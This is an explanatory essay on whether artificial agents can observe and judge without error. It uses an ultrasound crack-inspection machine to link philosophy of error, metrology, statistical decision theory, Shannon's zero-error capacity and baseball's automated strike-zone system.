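# Error-free observation and error-free judgment in artificial agents

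## What counts as an error, in observation and in judgment

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and then gives an answer or acts. It can go wrong in what it takes in (observation) or in what it concludes (judgment). Philosophers asked whether the senses or reason could be free of error long before such machines existed. Engineers, statisticians and logicians have since taken up the question for machines, and they do not all mean the same thing by "error".

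Alexander Campolo notes in *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (2026) that the word "error" comes from a Latin term for wandering. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, astronomers and mathematicians looked for a single law behind the scatter of their measurements so that they could calculate the most probable value. Machine learning researchers gave up the single law and came to treat error as a quantity that training reduces step by step. In both traditions error is a matter of degree, whereas logicians usually mean something that is either present or absent, since a statement is either false or not.

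A machine that inspects metal parts with ultrasound can illustrate the two stages. A probe sends a pulse into each part and records the echoes. A gap inside the metal sends back an echo before the far wall does. From the recording, the machine produces a statement about the part, such as "there is a gap 4 millimetres below the surface". It then checks a drawing that shows where holes belong. If the drawing has no hole at that place, the machine prints "cracked"; otherwise it prints "sound".

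The agent takes a reading of the part (the raw recording), turns the reading into a report (the statement about the gap), and uses the report to reach an answer (the printed word). Observation covers the first two steps, and judgment covers the third, which also uses background knowledge such as the drawing. Papers on AI models usually call failures of observation "perception errors" and failures of judgment "reasoning errors".

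### Turing's two kinds of error

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing argued that people who say machines cannot make mistakes are confusing two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine outputs a false statement. Turing observed that philosophers like to ignore mechanical and electrical faults, and so discuss "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition cannot malfunction. These machines never make mistakes in the first sense, but they can still reach false conclusions. One might do nothing but type "0 = 1", or it might generalise from past cases by scientific induction, and Turing expected any such method to give wrong results occasionally.

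An error of conclusion is possible only if somebody has given the output a meaning. If the inspection machine lit a red or green lamp instead of printing words, a red light would be neither true nor false until the factory decided that red means "cracked". If the factory then swapped the meanings of the two colors, every correct answer would become an error, although nothing inside the machine had changed.

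In the imitation game described in Turing's paper, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, and perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong answers on purpose. A sample dialogue early in the paper gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. If a machine gave such an answer to pass for a person, the answer would be false but the machine would be doing exactly what its programmers wanted. Whether that is an error depends on the standard used to judge the output.

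### Whose standard makes an output wrong

The obvious candidate for the standard of error is the designer's purpose. In *The Ways of Error* (2009), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher ties error so closely to purpose that he denies machines err at all. He says that they malfunction, meaning they fail to work as their designer intended, and that only beings that act voluntarily commit errors. He and Turing disagree partly over a word, since both take the standard from people. But "malfunction" poorly describes a case where an inspection machine in perfect working order prints "sound" for a cracked part, and Turing's vocabulary covers that case.

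Users have purposes too, and *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) describes malfunction in terms of gaps between the function the designer intended and the purpose the user has in mind. If a designer builds a machine to find cracks and a buyer wants it to find rust, the buyer may call it an error when the machine passes a rusty part as sound, but the designer will not.

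Fred Dretske, an American philosopher of mind, wanted a standard that belongs to the system itself. The difficulty was that natural signs cannot be wrong. If something other than fire produced the smoke, then the smoke did not mean fire. A state that merely varies with its causes therefore cannot misrepresent them. Dretske's solution was to appeal to functions, which Edward Feser (2010) explains with a faulty doorbell. We take its ringing to mean that someone has pushed the button, even when nobody has, because the doorbell's function is to indicate this. People gave the doorbell its function, but Dretske proposed that biological need could give an organism's senses a function without anyone intending it. On this view, as *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* summarises it, a state whose function is to indicate darkness has the content "it's dark", and can have that content even in daylight.

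Dretske's own example shows how hard it is to say what a state's function is. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that align with the earth's field and guide them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. If a bar magnet is held nearby, they swim up and die. The internal magnets have misrepresented the direction of safe water if their function is to indicate it, but if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have represented it accurately. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal to functional meaning fails to establish that misrepresentation is possible, even with learning added to the account.

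Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a different difficulty. Perhaps nothing in the world has colour, in which case our colour experiences are all mistaken, and mistaken in the same way each time. Theories like Dretske's, which derive what a state represents from what it tracks, have trouble allowing for this. The same problem arises with instruments. If the probe always places gaps one millimetre too deep, someone who infers the meaning of its reports from its behaviour will be tempted to conclude that "4 millimetres" means 3, and that the reports are therefore correct.

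Engineers usually define errors against a specification, which states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of work on computing from circuits to algorithms, defines this in set notation. Let I be the possible inputs and O the possible outputs. A computation f is a set of pairs (i, o), and its specification f* is another set of such pairs. The computation is correct if every pair in f is also in f*. Because f* may contain several pairs with the same input, a specification can accept more than one output for that input. For example, it may accept either output for a part with a doubtful scratch.

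Philosophers of computing have based accounts of "miscomputation" on this. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, argue that malfunction, as philosophers of technology normally use the term, is only one type of miscomputation. Most of the errors in their taxonomy are made by people. It includes mistakes (conceptual errors that occur when the people responsible for the intention, the design and the code misunderstand one another), failures (such as badly formulated requirements), slips in the program text, and operational malfunctions of the hardware.

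Floridi and his co-authors describe a program that computes the factorial of a whole number by multiplying it by every smaller one down to 1. If a programmer writes addition where the multiplication belongs and leaves the rest of the rule alone, the program returns 11 for the input 4 instead of 24. It does so every time, on every working computer, because it carries out the flawed design perfectly. Floridi and his colleagues conclude that a particular copy of a program cannot fail to do what it is supposed to do in the way a worn screwdriver can; the fault always lies in the design or the hardware. Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, takes a stricter view, holding that a mechanism that is physically working properly does not miscompute, even if its programmer made a mistake. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, holds that to miscompute is to compute in violation of a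 norm, so a machine with a dead battery does not miscompute either, since it is not computing.

Systems that learn from examples do not fit this scheme easily, because nobody writes down their function. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) hold that a trained model has no functional specification of its own and that its function emerges from the training data. One can compare its output with the training examples, the facts or the user's request, and the results may differ. Buda, Manganini and Primiero also interpret Turing's errors of conclusion as failures of design. This narrows his idea, because his inductive machine may have an excellent design, be in perfect working order and still reach a false conclusion.

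In Tomas Petricek's dialogue *Miscomputation in software* (2017), the speakers run into the same problem with a bad translation by Google Translate. The program followed the specification of its learning algorithms. The real specification may have been to translate accurately, but one speaker calls that more a marketing slogan than a specification. The dialogue also includes a warning that anyone who treats the tests as the specification can no longer count anything as a failure of the program, only as a slip or a mistake. Similarly, Rescher points out that a court of final appeal is infallible by convention, since its ruling settles what the law is. An inspection machine would be infallible in the same empty way if the factory defined "cracked" as whatever the machine labels "cracked".

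For the question of error-free observation and judgment to have any substance, the specification has to refer to the world. The output "cracked" is correct if and only if the part has a crack, however the machine arrived at it.

### Falsity, bad reasoning and ignorance

Rescher divides errors into cognitive, practical and evaluative ones, according to whether they concern belief, action or worth. Printing "sound" for a cracked part is a cognitive error. If the sorting arm drops a part marked "cracked" among the good ones, the error is practical. A manager who considers scrapping a good part at least as serious as delivering a cracked one to an aircraft maker might be making an evaluative error. Rescher associates the word "judgment" with evaluation, but in the inspection machine it covers any conclusion drawn from a report, and the errors at issue are mostly cognitive. Rescher also distinguishes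 the extent of an error from its gravity. If John is in Brussels, placing him in Pago Pago is a larger error than placing him in Paris, but if what matters is that he was at the scene of a crime in Brussels, the two errors do the same damage.

Rescher calls a wrong result a substantive error and an inappropriate way of reaching a result a procedural error, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a factory inspects parts with ultrasound, and nearly every part that returned no echo from inside has proved whole when cut open. A crack parallel to the beam also returns almost no echo. A judge who concludes from the missing echo that a part with such a crack is sound has reasoned as well as anyone could, but is wrong. Another judge might call every part from the Friday shift cracked and happen to be right about this one. In Rescher's example, someone who consults a garage mechanic about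 an illness has committed a procedural error even if the advice turns out to be good.

Trained systems also make procedural errors, which Buda and colleagues call errors of justification. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs using photographs in which the wolves often stood on snow. Researchers used a technique for explaining the output of such models and found that the program was relying on the background. Its answers could be correct as long as the wolves were on snow, so counting only false answers would miss the error. This is a reason to count faulty procedures as well.

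Error also differs from ignorance. Rescher lists failing to accept a truth as an error of omission and accepting a falsehood as an error of commission. It is cleaner to call the first ignorance and only the second error. A machine that prints "cannot tell" leaves the factory uninformed but has told it nothing false about the part. Rescher does not count vagueness as error. If the gap lies 4.3 millimetres down, a report that places it between 3 and 5 millimetres is true, though less useful than a correct figure, while a report of exactly 4 millimetres is false. A judge who accepts nothing accepts nothing false, so suspending judgment always avoids cognitive error, whatever its drawbacks. The Stoics ascribed this policy to their ideal sage, and Descartes adopted his own version of it.

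### From a clean record to infallibility

People may mean very different things when they call a machine error-free. The weakest claim is that it has made no errors so far. For example, it may have inspected 10,000 parts and given the right answer for each. A machine that prints "sound" for every part will have the same record if all 10,000 parts were good.

The claim that an agent will not err is a prediction, and it can come true by luck. A machine that always prints "sound" will make no more errors if the factory never produces another cracked part.

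The claim that a machine cannot err is stronger than the claim that it never will, because it covers possible parts that never arrive as well as those that do. It is false of the machine that always prints "sound", because that machine would give the wrong answer if a cracked part arrived. "Infallible" properly means unable to err, and the class of questions it applies to must be stated. A pocket calculator might be infallible about sums of eight-digit numbers and useless for anything else.

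The strongest claim is that a machine is known to be unable to err, which requires the people making the claim to have grounds for it. A machine could be infallible without anyone having such grounds, but its infallibility would then be of little help to a buyer deciding whether to trust it.

How much this last claim requires depends on what knowledge is, and epistemologists disagree about that. Infallibilists hold that a person knows something only if that person's evidence guarantees its truth. Fallibilists agree that whatever is known must be true, but hold that a person can know it on evidence that falls short of a guarantee. Most contemporary epistemologists are fallibilists, in part because so little of what we ordinarily claim to know would meet the infallibilist standard. For a fallibilist, then, engineers may know that a machine is unable to err even if their evidence does not guarantee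 it, whereas an infallibilist would require that guarantee.

Rescher thinks natural infallibility is beyond human reach, but he points out that the belief in one's own fallibility is safe from error. If I am mistaken in thinking that some of my beliefs may be mistaken, then at least one of them is, and I was right. He lists other candidates for error-proof belief: elementary logic, "2 + 2 = 4", definitions, and reports of how things seem, such as "that leaf looks green to me". He objects that they convey no substantial information about the world. For example, when a straight stick looks bent in water, it is an error to say that it is bent, but not to say that it looks bent. Factory inspectors need to know its actual shape, which the report of how it looks doesn't give them.

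### The old claim that the senses do not err

Reports of how things seem are related to a much older idea, that the senses are never wrong and error enters only when the mind adds something to what they provide. If this idea were right, half of the inspection machine's problem would be solved. Three philosophers held quite different versions of it.

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, considered sensations infallible criteria of truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005). He believed that objects constantly shed thin films of atoms, which strike the sense organs directly. In *Letter to Herodotus*, he wrote that error comes from some other movement in ourselves, joined to the perception but distinct from it. If later experience contradicts what this movement adds, or fails to confirm it, the result is falsehood. He defended trusting all the senses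 by warning, in the twenty-fourth of his *Principal Doctrines*, that whoever rejects any single sensation, and does not separate it from opinion, will have no standard for judging anything. The enthusiasts' site EpicureanFriends quotes this doctrine in *All Sensations Are True*.

The claim by Epicurus's school that all perceptions are true relies on a thin notion of truth. According to a text in Long and Sedley's *The Hellenistic Philosophers*, even dreams and the figments of madmen are true, because they cause movement and what does not exist cannot move anything. In that sense every reading of the factory's ultrasound probe is also true, even one caused by a motor switching on next door, so the factory needs a stronger notion of truth.

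Aristotle, a generation or so earlier, had claimed less. UC Davis' *Philosophy 143 Lecture Notes* record that he rejected outright the view that everything which appears is true. Johnstone's *Aristotle on the Objects of Perception* sets out the three kinds of object he recognised: special objects, such as colour and sound, which only one sense can perceive; common objects, such as shape, size and movement, which several senses can perceive; and incidental objects, such as the fact that the pale figure over there is the son of Diares. Aristotle treats perception of the special objects as free from error. In *On the Soul*, he says that we are never wrong in seeing that there is colour before us, though we may be wrong about what is coloured or where it is. Later in the same work he qualifies even this, allowing that such perception may admit "the least possible amount of falsehood".

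Aristotle also knew that people misperceive colours. Arsenault (2025), in *Aristotle on Misperceiving*, counts at least seven places where Aristotle calls the perception of special objects inerrant or always true, and compares them with his discussions of colours that look wrong because of distance, poor light, contrast or impure liquid in the eye. Some scholars reconcile the two by placing the error in judgment or imagination. Others read "always true" as "true in normal conditions". Arsenault rejects both readings and argues that Aristotle used "true" in two ways. On his account, perception of a colour is always true in that it makes contact with a real colour, but it can be more or less accurate about which colour that is. On any of these readings, Aristotle's claim about special objects offers little support for treating the inspection machine's observations as error-free, because the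 size and position of a gap are common objects, and the fact that the gap is a crack is even further removed from the special objects.

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), agreed that the senses do not err, but his reason was that they do not judge at all, and truth and error are found only in judgments. Similarly, a thermometer without a scale cannot be wrong because it gives no reading. Arsenault remarks in a footnote that freedom from error is not quite the same as always being true. This distinction fits the contrast between Epicurus, who held that sensations are true, and Kant, who held that they can be neither true nor false.

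Applied to the machine, Kant's argument exempts only the probe's reading from error. The reading is a row of numbers and contains no claim, but the report "There is a gap 4 millimetres below the surface" is a claim, and it can be false before the machine has compared anything with a drawing. By Kant's standard, the report is already a judgment. Critics of the whole view object that human perception itself also involves inference. The observation that matters to a factory ends in a report, so Kant's argument does not make it free of error.

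### Observation and judgment combined

Here, observation counts as error-free when the report is true, and judgment counts as error-free when the answer is a proper conclusion from the report and the background knowledge. The inspection machine can then be in any of four conditions, depending on whether its observation, its judgment, both or neither are error-free.

| Observation | Judgment | An example |
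|---|---|---|
| Faultless | Faultless | The report places a real gap correctly, the drawing shows no hole there, and the machine prints "cracked" |
| Faultless | Faulty | The report places a drilled hole correctly, but the program skips the drawing and prints "cracked" |
| Faulty | Faultless | Electrical interference leads to a report of a gap in a whole part, the drawing shows no hole there, and the machine prints "cracked" |
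| Faulty | Faulty | The software reports gaps as solid metal and solid metal as gaps, and a programmer has also swapped the two answers |

The crack parallel to the beam led to a false answer even though neither stage was at fault. "No inner echo" was a true report and "sound" was the proper conclusion from it, but the part was cracked. It is unclear whether a better judge would have avoided the false answer or whether only a fuller report could have prevented it.

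When the report is true but the judgment is faulty, we would like to know whether some method of judging could rule out such errors, at least for certain kinds of questions. If the report is false and the judgment proper, the judge's other knowledge matters. A judge who has learned that interference is common at noon, when the motors start, might distrust the report and ask for another.

The case with faults in both stages is the strangest, because every part in the example still gets the right word. Rescher describes a man who must throw the left-hand switch when a light turns green and the right-hand switch when it turns red. He confuses red with green and left with right, so he performs perfectly. In the terms of *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, the judgment stage has masked the observation fault. If i is the part, m the faulty report and h the step from report to answer, the fault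 is masked whenever the pair (i, h(m)) belongs to the specification f*. Under the survey's definition there is then no error, whereas Rescher counts two that happen to cancel. If the specification also covered the reports, the faults would count as errors, as they do for Rescher. The difference would matter if a technician repaired the fault in the observation software, because every answer from then on would be wrong.

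## Sensing and the limits of a noisy signal

If a technician measures the same part twice with an ultrasound probe, the two numbers usually differ a little. Whether a report based on such numbers can be free of error depends on how far they can be from the true value, and on whether more or better readings can reduce that difference to zero. This question is framed in the terms of metrology, the science of measurement, and most of the answer comes from statistics and information theory.

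### Error and uncertainty in measurement

The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard source for measurement terms, defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012). If a hole lies exactly 10.0 millimetres below the surface of a steel test block and an inspection machine measures its depth as 11.2, 10.9, 10.8 and 11.1 millimetres, the errors are 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.1 millimetres.

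JCGM divides error into systematic and random components. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, while random error varies unpredictably and is measured from the average that an infinite number of repeats would give. If the average on the test block stayed at 11.0 millimetres however many readings the technician took, the systematic error would be 1.0 millimetre and the random errors of the four readings would be +0.2, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. Metrologists would call this machine fairly precise, because its readings lie close together, but not true, because their long-run average is off. From the scatter alone, a statistician would estimate the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the four-reading average at about 0.09 millimetres, but that average misses the depth of the hole by about eleven times as much.

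We can calculate the error on the test block because somebody knows where the hole is, but nobody knows this for a part from the production line, which is why the factory measures it. The true value of a quantity is a value consistent with its definition. One tradition in metrology treats this value as unique but unknowable in practice. Metrologists in another point out that no definition fixes every detail, so a whole set of values may fit. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod at 23 °C when the quantity of interest is its length at 20 °C. Even a perfect reading needs a correction, because steel expands as it warms. If the definition named no temperature, the rod would have a range of true lengths, and no instrument could identify a single correct one.

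Metrologists therefore report an uncertainty, a non-negative number that describes the spread of the values they attribute to the quantity, given the information they used. In "4.3 millimetres, give or take 0.2", the uncertainty is 0.2 millimetres. Unlike the error, which depends on where the crack really is, the uncertainty depends on what the people measuring it know. A result with a large uncertainty can happen to be almost exactly right. An offset that nobody has recognised can also leave a large error in a result whose stated uncertainty is small. A technician who finds the offset on the test block can subtract 1.0 millimetre from every later reading, but must then allow for not knowing the offset exactly.

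The definition of uncertainty is under dispute. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to replace the mathematical definition with the "doubt" that remains about the value after measuring. In a poll of about 450 people at a webinar in July 2025, two-thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification. The two working groups could not agree, so the draft of the fourth edition kept the old definition. ISO/IEC opened a ballot on the draft on 21 April 2026.

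On either definition, a single number for a continuous quantity is almost certain to have some error, if only because instruments have limited resolution. An instrument's resolution is the smallest change in the quantity that produces a perceptible change in the reading. If the machine shows depth in steps of 0.1 millimetres, a gap at 4.34 millimetres will appear as 4.3 even without noise. A less precise report, such as an interval, can avoid this error, and a count, such as the number of holes in a part, can be exactly right.

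Being "cracked", as the factory uses the word, is what JCGM calls a nominal property. Like the colour of a paint sample, it has no magnitude, so JCGM excludes it from measurement. The machine's answer can only be right or wrong, not slightly off, so we need to explain how a small error in a number can make that answer wrong.

### From a noisy number to a wrong word

Suppose the machine reduces each recording to one number, the strength of the echo from inside the part. In suitable units, the readings average 0 for uncracked parts and 2 for cracked parts. Each reading also contains noise, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The factory sends equal numbers of uncracked and cracked parts, and the machine has to label every one.

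At a reading of x, the bell curve for sound parts has a height proportional to e^(−x²/2), and the curve for cracked parts has a height proportional to e^(−(x−2)²/2). Dividing the second by the first gives e^(2x−2), which is how many times likelier the part is to be cracked than sound. This ratio equals 1 when x is 1, so the best rule is to print "cracked" above 1 and "sound" below it. A sound part reads above 1 when its noise exceeds one standard deviation, which happens 15.9% of the time, and a cracked part reads below 1 equally often. The machine is therefore wrong about 15.9% of parts, and no other rule does better with a single reading.

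This figure depends on the share of parts that are cracked. If only one part in a hundred were cracked, the cut-off with the fewest errors would rise to about 3.3. The machine would then miss nine in ten cracked parts and mislabel about 0.95% of all parts, hardly better than the 1% it would get wrong by labelling every part "sound".

Chemists guard against this by limiting each kind of mistake separately. JCGM defines a detection limit as the value at which an analyst has a stated chance of missing a substance, given a stated chance of reporting one that is absent. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry recommends a default of 5% for both. With noise like the probe's, a cut-off of 1.64 keeps false alarms to 5%, and a signal must then average 3.29 for the machine to miss only 5% of cases. The cracked parts average 2, so one reading is not enough to detect them by this standard.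 Averaging three readings is just enough, because it lowers the limit to 1.9.

Averaging works because independent random errors partly cancel. The noise in an average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the cut-off is √n standard deviations from both the average for sound parts and the average for cracked parts. With nine readings, that distance is three standard deviations, and the error rate (again with equal numbers of sound and cracked parts) falls to 0.135%. It never reaches zero, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit, and the average of any number of readings from a sound part could still come out above 1.

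Now suppose a replacement cable adds 1.2 to every reading and nobody notices. Sound parts now average 1.2 and cracked parts 3.2, but the cut-off is still 1. With a single reading, the machine classifies 58% of sound parts as cracked. As it averages more readings per part, the average for a sound part tends towards 1.2, which is above the cut-off, so the share of sound parts classified as cracked approaches 100%.

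| Readings averaged | Error rate without an offset | Error rate with an unnoticed offset of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| 9 | 0.135% | 36.3% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10²³ | 48.9% |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 50% |

With the offset, more data makes the machine worse. It also makes the fault harder to suspect, because the averages of repeated runs agree more closely.

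Some noise falls between these two cases because all readings of one part share it, but it differs from part to part. A rough patch of metal under the probe, for example, might raise all nine readings of one part and none of the next. If such shared disturbances account for a tenth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), averaging more readings cannot reduce the standard deviation below about 0.32 or the error rate below about 0.08%. The figure of 0.135% for nine readings assumes that they are independent, which is hard to arrange with one probe on one part.

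Zero error is possible if the noise has a limit. If the noise never reaches 1 in either direction, sound parts always read below 1 and cracked parts always read above 1, so a single reading is enough to tell them apart.

A limit on the noise is not enough by itself, though. If the noise can take any value between −1.5 and 1.5 with equal probability, sound parts read from −1.5 to 1.5 and cracked parts from 0.5 to 3.5. A reading below 0.5 proves that the part is sound, and one above 1.5 proves that it is cracked. One reading in three falls between these values and gives no evidence either way. If the machine takes nine independent readings of each part, all nine fall in this range for about one part in 20,000, and the machine has to guess.

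Zero error therefore depends on whether the ranges overlap at all, which is difficult to check. Engineers often assume normal noise because the sum of many small disturbances is close to normal near the middle of the curve, but few have data on what happens ten standard deviations out. The claim that the noise never reaches 1 is also an assumption about the extremes. Ten thousand readings within that limit do not prove that the next one will fall within it, and the limit has to cover the noise and any offset together.

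### The lowest error rate a reading allows

Statisticians call the 15.9% in the example the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any judge can reach from the given observations when every case needs an answer. For each possible reading, the lowest chance of error is 1 minus the probability of the part's most likely state, and the Bayes error is the average of these chances over all readings. This assumes that the judge knows how common each state is and how the noise behaves. The Bayes error is zero only if almost every reading leaves a single state possible.

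A real judge may do worse. If a programmer sets the cut-off at 1.5 instead of 1, the machine calls 6.7% of sound parts cracked and 30.9% of cracked parts sound, for an overall error rate of 18.8%. Of this, 15.9 percentage points are Bayes error and the remaining 2.9 are the judge's excess error. The excess comes entirely from readings between 1 and 1.5, where the machine prints the less likely answer. Moving the cut-off back to 1 would remove the excess error, but reducing the Bayes error requires a better observation.

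The split also accounts for the crack parallel to the beam, where a true report and a proper conclusion led to a false answer. If a part with such a crack produces the same report as a sound part, and most parts with that report are sound, the mistake is part of the Bayes error. Any judge given only that report would have to make more mistakes on sound parts to avoid this one.

Could clever processing get more out of the reading? The data processing inequality rules this out. Let Y be the true state of the part, X the reading, and Z whatever a program calculates from X alone. Information theorists measure what X reveals about Y by their mutual information, I(Y;X), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y, in bits, when someone learns X. The inequality is

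I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

The Bayes error based on Z is likewise never lower than the Bayes error based on X. Filtering, sharpening or enlarging a recording may help a poor judge use the information already in it, but cannot add information about the part. The inequality does not apply if the machine takes another reading or consults the drawing, since neither is calculated from X.

Processing can easily lose information, however. Suppose the machine takes nine readings, labels each one "cracked" or "sound", and goes by the majority. It will misjudge about 0.72% of parts, more than five times the 0.135% it misjudges when it averages the readings first. Readings of 1.1 and 4 both become "cracked", although the second is much stronger evidence. The order of these steps matters whenever an agent combines several sensors.

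Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, converts missing information into unavoidable error. Let M be the number of possible states and e the error rate. Write H(Y|X) for the uncertainty about Y that remains on average after someone learns X, and h(e) for −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e), the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong. Then

H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1).

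If e is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so H(Y|X) must also be zero. Error-free answers to every case are therefore impossible unless the observation removes all uncertainty about the state. In the inspection example, there is 1 bit to learn about each part (cracked or sound), and one reading provides about 0.49 bits on average. With M equal to 2, Fano's inequality then implies an error rate of at least about 11%. The true minimum is higher, at 15.9%, because the inequality gives only a lower limit. The inequality is more useful when the exact minimum is difficult to calculate. For example, a machine needs 4 bits to identify which of 16 equally likely depths a gap is at. If its sensor provides at most 3 bits, no software can bring the error rate below 12%.

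### Vanishing error and zero error

The inspection machine takes nine readings to get 1 bit, and it would need many more to cut the error much further. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed that communication can be made ever more reliable without sending messages ever more slowly. Engineers had long expected that greater reliability would require slower transmission, and that perfect reliability would require infinite slowness.

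A communication channel receives symbols and outputs symbols, with some probability of each output for a given input. Shannon assigned every channel a capacity C. *A Comparison of Signalling Alphabets* (1952) states his result that if a source produces information at a rate below C, a suitable code can make the receiver's error rate as small as desired, and that C is the largest rate with this property.

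A binary symmetric channel carries zeros and ones and flips each with a fixed probability, say, 10%. Sending every digit three times and taking the majority reduces the error to 2.8% but uses the channel three times per digit, and more repetition slows the message further. Because the channel's capacity is 0.53 bits per use, there are codes that send one digit for every two uses with an error of one in a million, or one in a trillion, if the sender encodes long blocks of digits together.

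An error probability "as small as desired" is still not zero. In *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956), Shannon looked for the highest rate at which anyone can transmit with zero probability of error. He called two input symbols adjacent if some output could have come from either, and proved that if every pair of inputs is adjacent, no code can be free of error. For any two code words, each position has some output that could have come from both, and these outputs in a row make up a received word that could have come from either code word. The receiver can decode it in only one way, so it will sometimes be wrong. For a code of M equally likely words, each n symbols long, the error probability is at least ((M − 1)/M) × pⁿ, where p is the smallest non-zero probability in the channel.

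In the binary symmetric channel, a received 1 may have been sent as a 1 or as a 0 that was flipped, so the two inputs are adjacent and the zero-error capacity is zero. With a flip probability of 10% and two code words of nine digits, the error probability cannot fall below one in two billion. Longer code words lower this limit, but never to zero. The inspection machine with normally distributed noise cannot be error-free either, since any reading could come from a sound part or a cracked one.

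Zero-error capacity depends only on which inputs a receiver could mistake for each other, not on how often it does so. If a binary channel randomly flipped one digit in a trillion, its ordinary capacity would be almost 1 bit per use, but its zero-error capacity would be zero. Zero-error capacity thus expresses mathematically the difference between not having erred so far and being unable to err.

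Some channels allow error-free transmission. *The Shannon Capacity of a Graph* (2013) explains the most famous of them with the letters P, B, V, D and T spoken over a bad line. A listener may confuse P with B, B with V, V with D, D with T, and T with P. The article acknowledges that the last confusion is unlikely, but including it completes the cycle. Each letter therefore has two neighbours that the listener might mistake it for. To avoid any risk of error, a speaker can use at most two letters, which must not be neighbours, such as P and V. These give four safe two-letter messages: PP, PV, VP and VV.

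A speaker can send more information without error by choosing pairs of letters instead of single letters. If we number the five letters from 0 to 4 around the circle, Shannon found five pairs that no listener can confuse: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. For example, a listener might confuse the first symbols of 12 and 24, since 1 and 2 are neighbours, but not the second, since 2 and 4 are not. Any two of the five pairs have symbols that can't be confused in at least one position. The rate is half of log₂ 5, or about 1.16 bits per use, compared with 1 bit for the two safe letters alone. Shannon could show only that the channel's zero-error capacity lay between 1.16 and 1.32 bits, and he had no general method for calculating it. László Lovász proved in 1979 that the capacity of this channel equals the lower figure.

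The five pairs show that two unreliable readings can together support a conclusion that is certain, but the speaker has agreed to say only those five of the 25 possible pairs. An agent that observes the natural world, such as one looking for cracks, can't rely on a restriction like this. It has to deal with whatever inputs turn up, including ones that look alike, and it can do little more than repeat or vary its readings. People can restrict the inputs when they design the thing that the agent observes. For example, a factory can stamp its parts with codes chosen so that no plausible smudge turns one into another. Even then, the guarantee holds only for the kinds of smudge the designer allowed for.

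### True reports that leave out what matters

Even an accurate, noise-free observation can be insufficient if states that require different answers produce the same reading. Suppose the probe has no noise, half the parts are cracked, and one crack in twenty lies parallel to the beam and returns no echo. Every reading is correct, yet the Bayes error is 2.5%. Taking a thousand more readings from the same position would not reduce this error, but a second probe at a right angle might eliminate it.

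Occlusion has the same effect on a camera. If a crate hides the far side of a part, the report "no crack on the visible side" may be true, but it doesn't show whether the far side is cracked. Moving the camera or turning the part will help, but a sharper lens will not. Some limits of this kind come from physics, since no single measurement can distinguish some quantum states with certainty.

Coarse sampling is a less obvious case. A probe that takes a reading every 5 millimetres can miss a 2-millimetre crack even if every reading is correct. When a signal varies over time, coarse sampling can also suggest something that is not there. Suppose an instrument samples a vibration 10 times a second. A vibration of 9 cycles per second gives exactly the same readings as an equally strong one of 1 cycle per second if both peak at the first sample. This is because, at each later sample, the faster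 vibration is as far short of a whole number of cycles as the slower one has advanced. Nobody can tell from the readings which vibration produced them, even though every reading is exact.

If a signal contains no frequency above a certain limit, samples taken at more than twice that frequency determine it completely. This mathematical guarantee assumes exact samples and, in principle, an unlimited run of them. It also assumes that no higher frequencies are present, which the samples alone can't establish. Engineers usually place a filter before the sampler to remove those frequencies.

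### Line calls and strike zones

For some calls in sport, the rule is simple and nearly all the difficulty lies in measurement. In tennis, a ball is out if it lands without touching the line or the court inside it. In baseball, a pitch that the batter lets pass is a strike if it crosses a certain zone above home plate, and a ball otherwise. In the 2026 season, Major League Baseball (MLB) began letting players challenge the umpire's call and have an automated ball-strike system (ABS) decide.

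According to *Looking ahead to MLB's new Ball-Strike Challenge System*, twelve cameras in each ballpark track the ball with technology similar to that used for tennis lines. The strike zone is a flat rectangle 17 inches wide that extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Once the system has the ball's position and the batter's height, it judges the pitch by comparing a few numbers.

The league puts the margin of error at about one-sixth of an inch, which appears to be a typical error rather than a maximum. *Automated Ball-Strike System* cites figures that MLB officials gave the sports publication The Athletic: the median margin in 2026 spring training was about 0.16 inches, and the system places a pitch within 0.39 inches with 95% confidence and within 0.48 inches with 99% confidence. The last two figures fit a simple model in which the sideways and vertical errors are independent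 and normal, each with a standard deviation of about 0.16 inches. Under that model, if pitches are spread evenly near the edge, a pitch recorded as missing one side of the zone by 0.1 inches actually touched it about 27% of the time. The figure falls to about 3% at 0.3 inches and about 0.1% at half an inch.

ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) reports the criticism that the system's margin of error is larger than the distance by which some overturned calls were missed. That is correct, and the system is far from certain about those calls. This does not mean the umpire's call should stand, because in the model the pitch is still more likely to be on the recorded side of the line. Unlike the challenge system, MLB's grading of umpires uses a buffer zone around the edge of the strike zone, where the umpire's call stands because of measurement uncertainty.

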